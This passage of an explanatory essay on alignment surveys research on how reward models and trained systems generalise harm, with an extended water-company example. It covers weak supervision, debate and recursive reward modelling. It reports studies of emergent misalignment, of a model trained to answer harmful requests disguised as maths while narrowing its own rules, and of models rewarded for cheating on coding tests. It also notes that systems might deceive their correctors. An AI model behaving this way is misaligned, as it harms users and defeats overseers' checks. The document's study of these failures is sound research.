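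On the collection they had learned from, the students scored on average only 1 percentage point below a model trained on correct labels. On the others, they scored 6.4 points below a model trained on correct labels for that collection. Le and colleagues then worked out how much of this loss came from the weak supervisor's mistakes. For this they also needed a strong model trained on correct labels from the student's own collection, which let them split the loss into two parts:

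loss = (correct labels there − correct labels here) + (correct labels here − weak labels here)

Each term is the accuracy, on the new collection, of a strong model trained with those labels. "Here" is the collection the student learned from, and "there" is the new one. In one of the worst cases, a strong model trained on correct labels from the new collection was 72.64% accurate, and one trained on correct labels from the old collection was 60.98% accurate. The student, trained on weak labels from the old collection, was 54.42% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Moving between collections therefore accounts for 11.66 points of the 18.22-point loss, and the weak labels account for the other 6.56.

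On average, moving between collections accounted for 5.2 points of the loss and weak labels for 1.2, so four-fifths of the loss would have remained if every label had been correct. If this holds more widely, perfecting the labels on cases people can judge will solve only the smaller part of the problem.

The 5.2-point difference probably overstates how badly the concepts transferred. The collections differ in how they were labeled as well as in subject matter. One records which of two replies a person preferred, another uses grades from several annotators, and a third uses ratings by GPT-4. A reward model that had learned one standard perfectly would still lose points when tested against another. The students also beat their own weak supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers, so their performance weakened on new collections but did not collapse.

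The performance gap recovered can be misleading when the gap is small. In one experiment, the weak supervisor was 71.05% accurate and the ceiling was 71.31%, a gap of 0.26 percentage points. A student that reached 73.80% therefore "recovered" over 1,000% of the gap.

That student was trained with ANCHOR, which penalises moving the model's internal representations too far from their starting point. The idea is that the pretrained model already represents much of what matters to people, and that training on one narrow collection damages those representations. ANCHOR cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 but barely changed the rest, so the total loss fell only from 6.4 points to 5.5.

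Most of these results for reward models are accuracies on fixed pairs of replies. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models, and Le and colleagues only chose the best of four replies, which is a very weak search. A 5-point loss of accuracy on fixed pairs is weak evidence about which errors a policy would find if it searched for them.

### What predicts success

Success seems to depend most on what the student model had already learned. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this using reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They weakened the supervision by training on as few as eight problems, by grading against wrong answers, or by basing rewards on signals such as the model's own output instead of correct answers.

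A Qwen model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics kept improving its training reward for 302 steps on just eight mathematics problems. By then it had gained 30 percentage points on a standard mathematics test and 10 on science questions it had not trained on. A Llama model without that earlier training reached its maximum reward after 55 steps, but gained only 11 points in mathematics and 4 in science. It had mostly memorised the eight problems. When Rahman and colleagues corrupted half or more of the answers, the Llama model's mathematics test results got worse, but its training reward stayed much the same.

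A quickly rising reward was therefore usually a bad sign in these experiments, though there were exceptions. On one of the graph puzzles, a Llama model that reached its maximum reward after 29 steps gained slightly more than a Qwen model that took 150. Rahman and colleagues also found that they could predict success before training from whether a model's written reasoning supported its answers. Models whose reasoning did not justify their correct answers tended to memorise. The variety of a model's answers did not predict success by itself.

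The researchers then tested whether prior knowledge was the cause. They trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text, then on worked examples with explicit reasoning. It then generalised under all three kinds of weak supervision, where it had previously failed. The worked examples were necessary, and the additional text made them more effective.

Other studies support this conclusion. Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, and they suspect that success depends on how prominently the student already represents the concept. ANCHOR helps by preserving what the model learned in pretraining. These results give some support to the hope that a reward model that understands organs would recognise a new way of damaging them.

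Unfortunately, this favours the subjects where people need the least help. People have written a lot about mathematics, so pretraining covers it thoroughly, but nobody has written about undiscovered biology. Rahman and colleagues could also use a program to check final answers, which isn't possible for harm in general.

### A correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained by reinforcement learning acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the reward is entirely correct, because the agent earns high reward in training as long as its goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour there.

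Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied transfer in simple mazes. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. This reward contained no errors. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to first. They trained 108 agents, some on one object and some on two objects in succession, and tested each on all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

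The agents' choices in these new mazes were fairly consistent, even though their training hadn't specified how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the same formula that turns comparisons into scores in reward learning. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for 90% of the remaining pairs.

Agents were trained to find a red cross, so their training could not show whether the colour or the shape mattered. The agents mostly chose by shape, and crosses attracted them more strongly than any other feature. This matches a known tendency of the type of neural network used. If the designer had wanted red things, the agents would have chosen a black cross over a red ring, despite performing perfectly in training.

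Agents trained to seek one object and then retrained on another still tended to value features of the first. When both objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences.

The argument about fitting functions to labels left open which concept a network will learn when several fit the training cases equally well. The maze results suggest that the choice need not be random, and that it may depend on which features the network picks up most easily and on what it learned first. Brown and Young could predict the agents' choices fairly well from their training history, using a model with only a few adjustable numbers. Mazes with coloured shapes are very different from judgements about harm, but if something similar works for large language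 models, developers might find out in advance which substitute for harm a system is likely to learn.

In a sense, there was no right way to generalise from the red cross, because nobody had decided whether a black cross or a red ring was better. Real designers usually have an intention that would settle such a case, even if they never stated it. The memory additive is more like the maze, because people have not decided what they want.

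### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

If a general concept of harm guides a model's behaviour, then training the model to do one harmful thing might change its behaviour everywhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported such an effect, called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

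This result is alarming, but it is also evidence that language models can connect very different kinds of bad conduct. If a model represented insecure code and cruel advice as unrelated, we would not expect training on one to change the other. If bad behaviour can spread so widely from narrow training, perhaps good behaviour can too. The shared concept may not be harm itself, though, because a concept of conduct that people would condemn would produce the same pattern.

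Newer work shows that transfer can also be narrow. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 training steps, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% for new requests in mathematical form. It rose somewhat for requests disguised as code, but hardly at all for plain requests, requests set in a story, or requests that began with "Hypothetically".

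As expected, the model kept refusing plain harmful requests, since the training had punished harmful answers to them. Worryingly, a developer who tested only plain requests would have found nothing wrong. The model's good conduct in one form of a situation was no evidence of how it would act in another form that it evidently treated as different, although a person would see the same harm in both.

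Khursheed and colleagues also asked whether teaching the model good values first would protect it. They trained copies of the model to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm, lying and cheating on evaluations. This is called character training. They then rewarded these copies for breaking the rules.

Character training slowed the change but did not stop it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, and after 120 steps they were about as bad as the original model. Models whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference, although the only substantive reason given was that following them served American interests, an unusual justification for a rule against harm.

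The models also changed how they talked about harm. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. For instance, a model that had learned not to help with serious harm reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Its reasoning still included the rule but applied it more narrowly. The reward caused this failure to extend a concept, in a case that any person could judge. The written reasoning may not have produced the answers, since a model may justify a response it would have given anyway.

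In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks too, but they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training. So the constitution kept some influence on tasks that the later rewards did not cover. The study is limited as a guide to ordinary training because the rewards were deliberately bad and the model was fairly small. But developers do sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, and the researchers suggest that this may have contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents broke rules they knew about.

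### Every test needs an answer key

All experiments on weak supervision can only use questions that people are able to answer, and better design can't remove this limit. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* acknowledges that its results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which people could hardly produce reliable labels no matter how much effort they put in.

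Researchers also use the right answers to choose their methods. Burns and colleagues checked their students against them many times while developing their techniques, although they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks to guard against fooling themselves. A developer could not do this for cases that nobody can judge. If the ordinary method, the confidence term and ANCHOR gave three different scores for the hidden poison, she would have no way to tell which method was best.

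There are reasons to think that weak models make different kinds of mistakes from people, which is a problem for the analogy between them. Language models are trained extensively to predict human opinions, including mistaken ones, but not to predict the errors of a small model like GPT-2. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that future systems may copy their human supervisors' errors much more easily than the student models in their experiments copied the errors of weak models. Larger students copied fewer errors in those experiments, but this trend might not hold, or might even reverse, with human supervisors.

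Human errors can also be more uniform. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time usually labels some cases of every kind correctly, and the student can learn from these. But if hurried raters judge additives by how people feel an hour later, they will approve every compound that slowly damages the kidneys. The data would then contain no correct labels for these compounds, so the student would have to reject labels that are consistently wrong.

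Another difference is that the students may have seen the answers before. Science questions like those in the tests are common on the internet, so the labels may only have drawn out something the student had already learned. Knowledge that people don't have can't be in anything they've written, and it may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with an image model pretrained without category labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor. But when Jeon and colleagues used the same two models with pictures from new places, the advantage nearly disappeared.

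Researchers could make the analogy closer. Burns and colleagues propose having eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models, which would at least replace small models' mistakes with human ones. The water company could train a reward model only on acute poisons and harmless compounds, then test it on substances that epidemiologists have already linked to slow organ damage. It would have to make sure that the model had not been trained on text about those substances. A good result would be evidence that the model can judge the kidney-damaging compound, but weaker evidence that it can judge the hidden poison, because scientists already understood every substance in the test.

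## Can a system be built to extend a concept, or to stop where it no longer applies?

An ordinary reward model scores every additive the water company shows it, however strange the additive is. Researchers have proposed systems that, in strange cases, would work out how a concept like harm should change, correct for the mistakes people probably make, or refuse to act. The published tests are small, and several proposals exist only as arguments or theorems.

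### Concept extrapolation

People usually define a goal using features that occur together in every case they know. Armstrong calls it model splintering when those features stop occurring together, and concept extrapolation when the goal is extended to the new cases. In a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *18* (2022), he gives temperature as an example. The everyday idea of heat has since split into at least two concepts, a quantity in physics and the way a warm room feels. His slides, *“Generalised” models*, mention a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose strong preferences didn't settle what he should want once Yugoslavia broke up.

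Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, gives a simple formal version. A system describes the world with a list of features F and a probability distribution Q over the values those features take together. Its goal is a reward R that depends on the features. Splintering replaces the old model with a new one:

(F, Q) → (F′, Q′)

The system then needs to find new features that still let it act effectively, which Armstrong calls empirical generalisation. Value generalisation also requires a new reward R′, which extends R to the new features in a way people would want. For example, a system playing a boat-racing game could discover through empirical generalisation alone that circling forever earns the most points. It would need value generalisation to infer that the people who told it to earn points didn't want the boat to go round in circles.

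Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark with a similar structure. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad", so a reward for smiles and a reward for the word "happy" give the same score on every picture. If the system is later given smiling faces marked "sad", the two rewards give different scores, and the method should return both as candidates. A person can then choose between them by answering one yes-or-no question.

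Labelled examples alone can leave more than two candidates. Armstrong describes pictures with one zero above another, labelled "zero", and pictures with one 1 above another, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also distinguish the pictures. He found that unlabelled pictures can narrow this down. If the system is given many pictures with a zero above a 1, it can identify the top and bottom digits as the features that vary separately. So the method needs labels for the old cases and unlabelled examples of the new ones, and it produces a short list of possible rewards.

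The best-known test uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward only by collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it elsewhere. The agents missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes how an agent using ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, handled the same problem. This agent kept learning in the new levels, but without reward information. The algorithm compared observations from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate rewards. One extra bit of information was used to select the right one, and the agent then went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent got stuck.

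Varying the coin's position in training is a simpler remedy that also works in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. But designers can only do this if they realise that the coin's position matters. ACE is more useful if they don't, because it can detect from unlabelled levels that the coin is no longer always at the end. It still requires such levels, and somebody has to supply the extra bit.

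The hidden poison fits "passes every test" but not "harms nobody". No test result shows this difference, and nobody could say which candidate is right. The kidney-damaging compound is more promising because medical records might eventually show the difference, and epidemiologists could then say which candidate is right.

Armstrong also suggests ruling out label predictors. Suppose a system learns about happiness from videos of happy people. He accepts that a goal about the videos will always fit the training data best. But he thinks a goal about the actual people in them is also fairly easy to find, and far easier than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could rule out the goal about videos, the next candidate might be close to what they wanted. He strongly believes this but says he has not proved it. For harm, ruling out "what raters say" may not be enough, because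 the next candidate might be "what raters would say after another hour".

### The value generalisation programme

In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme to build value generalisation into AI systems. A system would first learn to recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values, and stop when it is. With more progress, it would identify which concepts are relevant to the situation, so that it could ask a person a useful question. Eventually it would weigh those concepts and decide for itself, with less and less help.

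Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts but bad at choosing them. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a chicken. In it, a man grabs a "fellow" by the neck and argues that the fellow isn't human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model answered that the fellow was human. Its answer mentioned the resemblance to the Diogenes story, but not the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

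One misleading prompt is weak evidence, and Armstrong admits that this one was misleading. A forum commenter objected that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, whereas the model had only a few words. The commenter estimated that a phrase like "a featherless biped" gives a model about 83 bits of information, far less than a person gets from a glance. Armstrong agreed that a program trained to describe scenes would solve this problem, but he expects such programs to fail somewhere else. He points to self-driving cars, which he says still need human oversight because they can't deal consistently with novel situations.

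The case for a deliberate programme depends on whether easier methods would work, such as making models larger and training them on more data. Armstrong objects that a model might learn to work out what people would want and still pursue something else. He also points out that reality can correct a model's mistaken beliefs about the world, but nothing similar corrects its values. A model built only to predict events can drop the concept "human" if describing the world in terms of atoms gives better predictions, whereas a system meant to protect humans has to keep some version of that concept.

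Another method is for people to keep correcting the system. Armstrong accepts that enough corrections might eventually teach it to generalise properly, but says this has not worked so far. The system might also learn to deceive the people correcting it before it learns to share their values. These objections don't prove that correction will fail, and they would be weaker if models needed steadily fewer corrections on new kinds of cases.

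A different reply is that language models already generalise values about as well as people do. One commenter argued that pretraining copies human psychology, including human values, into the model. On this view, the model would be uncertain about situations no society has met, as a person would be. Systems would start out roughly as well aligned as humans, and developers would mainly need to avoid ruining that with later training. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, rewards for bad behaviour weakened a model's stated principles, which suggests that preserving alignment would be hard. The experiments don't show that the pretrained model lacked the ability Armstrong wants to build.

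His programme is also hard to assess because he won't describe all of it. He thinks people notice, without reasoning in words, that a situation is unusual, and he wants to copy the structure of that ability, citing the psychologist Gary Klein's work on expertise. He told a commenter that the research would therefore not mainly consist of training on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems, though such transcripts would help a system reach verdicts. He calls his initial results promising.

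Another commenter asked how anyone would verify that a system was meeting its moral goals. Armstrong answered that developers could test, and to some extent prove, that a system generalises human values at least as well as any human would. The tests would have the same limit as the experiments on weak supervision, because they need cases where people already know how the value should extend. A proof would need a mathematical definition of good generalisation, and Armstrong warns that a formal guarantee holds only as long as its definitions keep their meaning in the real world.

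Armstrong admits that the research could make AI systems more capable as well as safer. To extend a goal such as making people smile, a system would have to learn how smiling relates to hormones, brain activity and reported happiness, and which of these can change without the others. That knowledge would be useful for many other purposes. An algorithm that can extend any human value to a new situation could probably extend an intermediate goal, such as acquiring money, equally well. He intends to look for methods without this side effect but isn't optimistic about finding any.

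This is part of why he prefers a company, which could keep dangerous results private and let an ethics board decide what to release. (He also wants to start while systems are still weak.) He concedes that investors and staff would pressure such a board, and that the pressure could affect him too. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the method works.

### Learning from labels that people later overturned

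*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner has to add another rule. It would be better if the robot inferred from these rules that it shouldn't break any vases. The post asks whether a system could generalize much further, inferring from rules like "Don't vacuum the cat" that it shouldn't imprison small children. The system might instead learn to manipulate the person who writes the rules.

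In a separate online discussion, a commenter proposed a way for a system to learn how people's judgements go wrong. Each situation gets a familiarity score F, which is high when people understand it quickly and fully. The system relies on people's labels where F is high. At medium F, it learns from cases in which people thought carefully and decided their first label was wrong. It also assumes that some labels at low F are wrong in ways that no amount of thought would reveal, and tries to infer which ones from the pattern at medium F.

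This might help with the kidney-damaging compound. If people had repeatedly approved substances that they later found caused slow damage, the system could learn to discount quick approvals of anything that builds up in the body. It would be less likely to simply predict people's labels, because its training would include the assumption that people are sometimes wrong.

Extrapolating from medium to low familiarity is difficult. Suppose people's labels are wrong 1% of the time when F is 0.9, and 10% of the time when F is 0.5. If errors rise in a straight line, 19% of labels will be wrong when F is 0.1. If errors multiply by ten each time F falls by 0.4, all of them will be wrong. Both assumptions fit the two observed error rates, and even with the correct rate, the system couldn't identify which labels to reverse.

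A critic's main objection in the discussion was that the system needs a prior over correct judgements, meaning starting assumptions about which judgements are likely to be right. The prior has to be good enough that learning from familiar cases leads to the right conclusions about cases where nobody could give feedback even in principle. Writing down such a prior may be nearly as hard as solving the original problem. The critic also doubted that "correct judgements" had a clear meaning in those cases, which is a serious problem for the memory additive but not for the hidden poison.

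The proposer, who hadn't expected the idea to work as stated, replied that people know some signs of failure in advance. For example, they can distrust an answer that seems seductive or a plan that pushes a goal to an extreme. The same discussion includes a related idea, in which designers search for cases the reward function gets wrong. If they can find these cases about as well as the AI can, they can add them to the training data with a low score. The water company's chemists could invent compounds that would fool a rater and label them as harmful, since whoever designs a slow poison knows what it does, but they couldn't do this for harms that depend on biology nobody has discovered.

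F also has to reflect whether people understand a situation, not just whether it looks familiar. A glass of clear water looks familiar even if it contains a new compound whose effects nobody understands, so a system that based F on appearances would rely completely on the rater's approval. If a policy earned more reward in familiar situations, training could also reinforce making unfamiliar ones look ordinary.

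### Modelling what the judge believed

Sometimes a judge gives the wrong label because she is mistaken about what happened. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, judges approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. The learning program therefore rewarded the hand for hovering there. If the program had accounted for the judges' mistaken belief, it could have inferred that they liked grasping.

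Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this idea into a mathematical theory. They assume that a person cares about a list of features and gives each one a weight R. An outcome's true value depends on the features it really has, written λ, while the person's feedback depends on the features she believes it has, written ε:

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ

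feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ

The system has to work out the weights from the feedback. This requires knowing the list of features, which of them each outcome really has, and which of them the person thought it had. The system can then calculate the value of outcomes she misjudged or never saw.

In one of their examples, a judge overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. The example can be simplified to two features, whether a program works and whether it has a flaw. Suppose the judge gives a working program 3 points and takes off 5 for a flaw. If she misses the flaw in a working program, she gives it 3, although by her own standards it deserves −2. A learner that ignores her beliefs will conclude that a working program with a flaw is worth 3.

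A learner that knows what she believed will conclude only that a working program is worth 3. It learns nothing about flaws, because she didn't know the program had one. Her feedback would be the same whether flaws had a weight of −5, 0 or +10, and a learner that settled on +10 would seek out flawed programs. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined. They prove that it consists of every change to the value of outcomes that results from changing the weights in a way that leaves all the feedback the same.

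Now the judge sees another working program, whose flaw is obvious, and gives it −2. Since working is worth 3, the flaw must be worth −5. The learner can then use her own standards to correct her score for the program she misjudged to −2, even if she never notices her mistake.

The ambiguity disappears if adding, subtracting and scaling the combinations of features the judge believed she saw can produce every combination that can really occur. A pair of numbers can record whether a program works and whether it is flawed, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge believed the first program was (1, 0) and the second was (1, 1). Together these pairs can produce any other pair, but (1, 0) alone cannot produce (1, 1). Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for a missing example. In another of the paper's examples, four stories reveal how much a child likes each of four features, but three are enough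 if the learner knows in advance that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

This is the only one of these methods that could, in theory, score the hidden poison correctly when people can't judge it. People have seen organ failure from other causes and judged it to be very bad. If the system represents the fact that the compound destroys an organ, it can use their judgement of organ failure instead of their approval of the clear water. But, as with the direct translator, the system must already represent something that no toxicologist knows, and developers must be able to find it among the system's internal representations.

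The memory additive is a harder case. No judge has ever believed she was looking at people who share memories, so her feedback can't determine how much weight this feature should have. Her list of features may not even include it.

The assumptions are demanding for ordinary cases too. Lang and Forré assume that the judge gives exact numerical scores and that her values are a weighted sum of features. Because nobody has a complete list of the features people care about or a precise model of people's beliefs, they prove that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They tentatively suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such a model, but their paper is theoretical. If the model of the judge's beliefs is wrong, using it could make things worse, because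 the system would overrule correct judgements.

### Acting cautiously when the candidates disagree

A system that can't tell which reward function is right could still avoid actions that any plausible candidate considers terrible. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. Their system treats the written function as evidence about what the engineers want, and not as the goal itself:

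P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The system assumes that engineers probably chose a reward function that led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If those environments contained grass and dirt but no lava, the function gives evidence of how the engineers value grass and dirt, but almost none of how they value lava. Many reward functions therefore remain possible, including some that make lava a disaster. A planner that prepares for the worst of them will avoid lava.

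The candidate scores need a common reference point for this to work, because adding a constant to a reward function changes its worst-case score without changing any preference. For the water company, the natural reference is the present treatment, which scores 0. In the example below, each additive gets a score for its combined effect on bacteria and on residents' health. A rater gives the quick verdict, epidemiologists give the fifteen-year verdict, and the last column shows the true value.

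| Additive | Quick verdict | Fifteen-year verdict | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe new compound | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kidney-damaging compound | 4 | −10 | −10 |
| Hidden poison | 5 | 5 | −10 |

A system that uses only the quick verdict will choose the hidden poison. If it also predicts the fifteen-year verdict and compares the additives by the worse of their two scores, it will reject the kidney-damaging compound, but it will still rank the hidden poison (5) above the safe compound (3). Both verdicts are wrong about the hidden poison in the same way, so their agreement isn't evidence that it is safe.

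Adding the true values as a third candidate would solve this, but nobody knows how to supply them. The company could instead add the possibility that any sufficiently new compound is a poison. The system would then avoid the hidden poison, but it would also reject the safe compound, because nobody can measure any difference between the two.

In tests of safety judges by Lee and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed half of the harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. A system that flagged replies for review only when the two judges disagreed would have let that half through. If developers trained a policy to avoid such disagreement, they would also be rewarding it for finding mistakes that the judges share.

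Armstrong suggests combining candidate goals instead of preparing for the worst. One way is to add up their logarithms, which gives each goal diminishing returns. Suppose a system has ten units of resources to divide between two goals, each worth the number of units it gets. An even split scores ln 5 + ln 5, or about 3.2, while a nine-to-one split scores about 2.2. Giving nothing to one goal scores minus infinity. So the system will compromise, and Armstrong thinks many compromises between values such as liberty and freedom from pain would still produce very good worlds.

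This doesn't work for goals that are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, gave the example of two candidate goals, one to keep a bank balance high at all times and the other to make it low once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, no compromise between them is possible. Armstrong would ignore a sudden reversal like this unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it, and he admits that his way of combining goals is a placeholder. It may work better for the memory additive. The company could sell the additive in bottles to adults who want it and keep it out of the pipes, which would partly satisfy both those who value independence and those who fear loneliness.

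### Staying close to known examples

Yudkowsky's conservative concepts are another form of caution. Suppose an AI has to make a burrito and nobody has told it about botulinum toxin. Designers could add a poisoned burrito to the training data as a negative example, but they would have to think of every other poison too. A conservative system would make something that closely resembles burritos people have already eaten safely. Those burritos didn't contain the toxin, so the system would leave it out without having heard of it.

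Christiano (2016) replied that this adds little. He feels hopeless about the project if designers hope that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito in the intended way. But if "burrito" means whatever a judge they can run would accept after enough time, a learner that can recognise clear examples of burritos will earn a high reward by making them, so it will be careful without a special mechanism.

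Yudkowsky asked whether this judge could detect poisons its makers didn't know about. He thinks staying near known burritos is much simpler than defining an ideal judge. Christiano thinks the judge may need to be only modestly more capable than the system making the burritos. If it checks 1% of them, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each check as the maker uses on each burrito, and this increases the total computing power used by only half. He regards finding a way for such a judge to win as the biggest open problem in his approach.

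For the water company, the extra computing power might be enough to find kidney damage in existing medical records. It would help much less with the hidden poison if no record contained any trace of the effect. Staying close to compounds that people have drunk for decades would avoid both poisons and the memory additive. But the company would need a good measure of closeness, because similar molecules can have very different effects. Methanol has one fewer carbon atom and two fewer hydrogen atoms than the alcohol in wine, and drinking a small amount of it can blind a person.

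### What caution costs

Refusing a new additive isn't automatically safe, since the present treatment may leave people ill. Suppose a new disinfectant would prevent 200 serious illnesses a year. Waiting fifteen years for the results of a study would mean 3,000 illnesses that the company could have prevented. If the compound is secretly a slow poison, it will give 20,000 residents kidney disease. Treating every illness as equally bad, the company should wait if the chance of a slow poison is above 15%:

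3,000 / 20,000 = 0.15

If the chance is 1%, adopting the compound causes 200 illnesses on average and prevents 3,000. A system that prepares for the worst case would still refuse it. To do better, the system needs a reliable probability, and there is no obvious way to get one for undiscovered biology. The track record of earlier compounds would help only if the new one resembled them in relevant ways.

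A system can also abstain, giving no score and leaving the decision to someone else. It can't abstain whenever something is new, because every situation is new in some respect. On almost any day, the Bitcoin blockchain is longer than it has ever been. Armstrong's programme therefore aims to detect only the changes that matter to people's values. If the system is too sensitive, the company gets many pointless questions and may start approving them without looking. If it isn't sensitive enough, it will act on a bad score when it should have asked.

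Asking a person works best when the person can find out the answer. An alert about the kidney-damaging compound could lead the company to start a study before putting the compound in the pipes. Residents could discuss whether they want the memory additive. But the company's toxicologists might run every test they have on the hidden poison, find nothing and approve it.

The system also has to decide what to tell people. Armstrong points out that a full list of predicted atomic positions would be accurate but meaningless to a person, while a summary requires judging which details matter. That judgement gets harder as the situation becomes stranger. He thinks a good system would sometimes say "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain", provided this was true and the system hadn't let the emergency develop. The person would have trouble telling this from manipulation.

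## Can AI assistance widen the range of situations people can judge?

People who can judge an AI system's claim for themselves don't have to wonder whether the claim is manipulative. So developers could use AI assistants to help people judge hard cases, then train the reward model on those judgements, instead of relying on the reward model to extend the concept of harm from easy cases. Researchers call this scalable oversight. For the water company, the aim would be to help people judge additives that nobody can judge unaided.

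### Training assistants in stages

Leike and colleagues call their version recursive reward modelling. People train a series of assistants, and each assistant helps them train the next. The water company might do it like this:

1. People train an assistant to summarise toxicology studies. Someone who has read a study can judge a summary of it, so ordinary reward learning is enough.
2. People train another assistant to look for omissions, such as an organ that no study examined. The summaries help them check whether each claimed gap is real.
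3. People train a system to propose additives. A toxicologist reads the summary and the list of omissions for each proposal, asks questions and gives it a score. The reward model learns from her scores.

By the last step, the reward model is learning from labels that the toxicologist could not have given alone. Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels is slow and expensive, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel.

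Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a related method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of the current model. Developers train the next model to reproduce the answers that the person and the copies reach together, then repeat the process with the new model.

The argument for recursive reward modelling works like a proof by induction. If people can train the first assistant well, and if each good assistant lets them train another good one, then every assistant in the series will be good. For this to work, each assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps people evaluate.

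The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses how additives affect unborn children, the system may settle on one that harms them but does well on every other measure. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant list what people should assess and another criticise the list. This would probably catch the kidney-damaging compound if the toxicologist had simply forgotten to ask for long-term studies.

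AI assistance would catch the hidden poison only if the assistant knew something about the undiscovered biology. An assistant that did could warn the toxicologist and also propose an experiment, such as growing cells in the compound and measuring a protein that nobody had thought to measure. If she ran the experiment and saw the cells die, she would have good evidence of harm without having to trust the assistant.

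### Do mistakes accumulate?

Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes at one stage cause bigger mistakes at the next. Suppose the verdict on an additive depends on ten steps, and each step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. All ten will be right only about 82% of the time:

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

With fifty steps, the chance that every step is right falls to about 36%. Leike and colleagues hope to reduce such errors by using several assistants and training some of them to look for mistakes. If a checker corrected four out of five mistakes at every step, all ten steps would be right 96% of the time. If it corrected only half, because it was built from a similar model and shared its blind spots, the figure would be 90%. Some mistakes also make no difference to the verdict.

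However, this calculation treats mistakes as random. A search for high scores favours misjudged additives, so mistakes could affect far more than 18% of the additives it finds.

### Debate and the single disputed step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge may not have to check every step, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

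*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a company's program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They narrow their dispute to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library the company is running. A person can look that up quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

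In an idealised setting, the judge has remarkably little to check. One debater writes down every step of a computation, the other points to a step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if a circuit of s logic gates can answer the question, the judge has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

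The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the disputed gate. The other three bits are the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads only 23 bits. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the question has an exact mathematical definition. None of these assumptions would be true of a debate about whether an additive is harmful.

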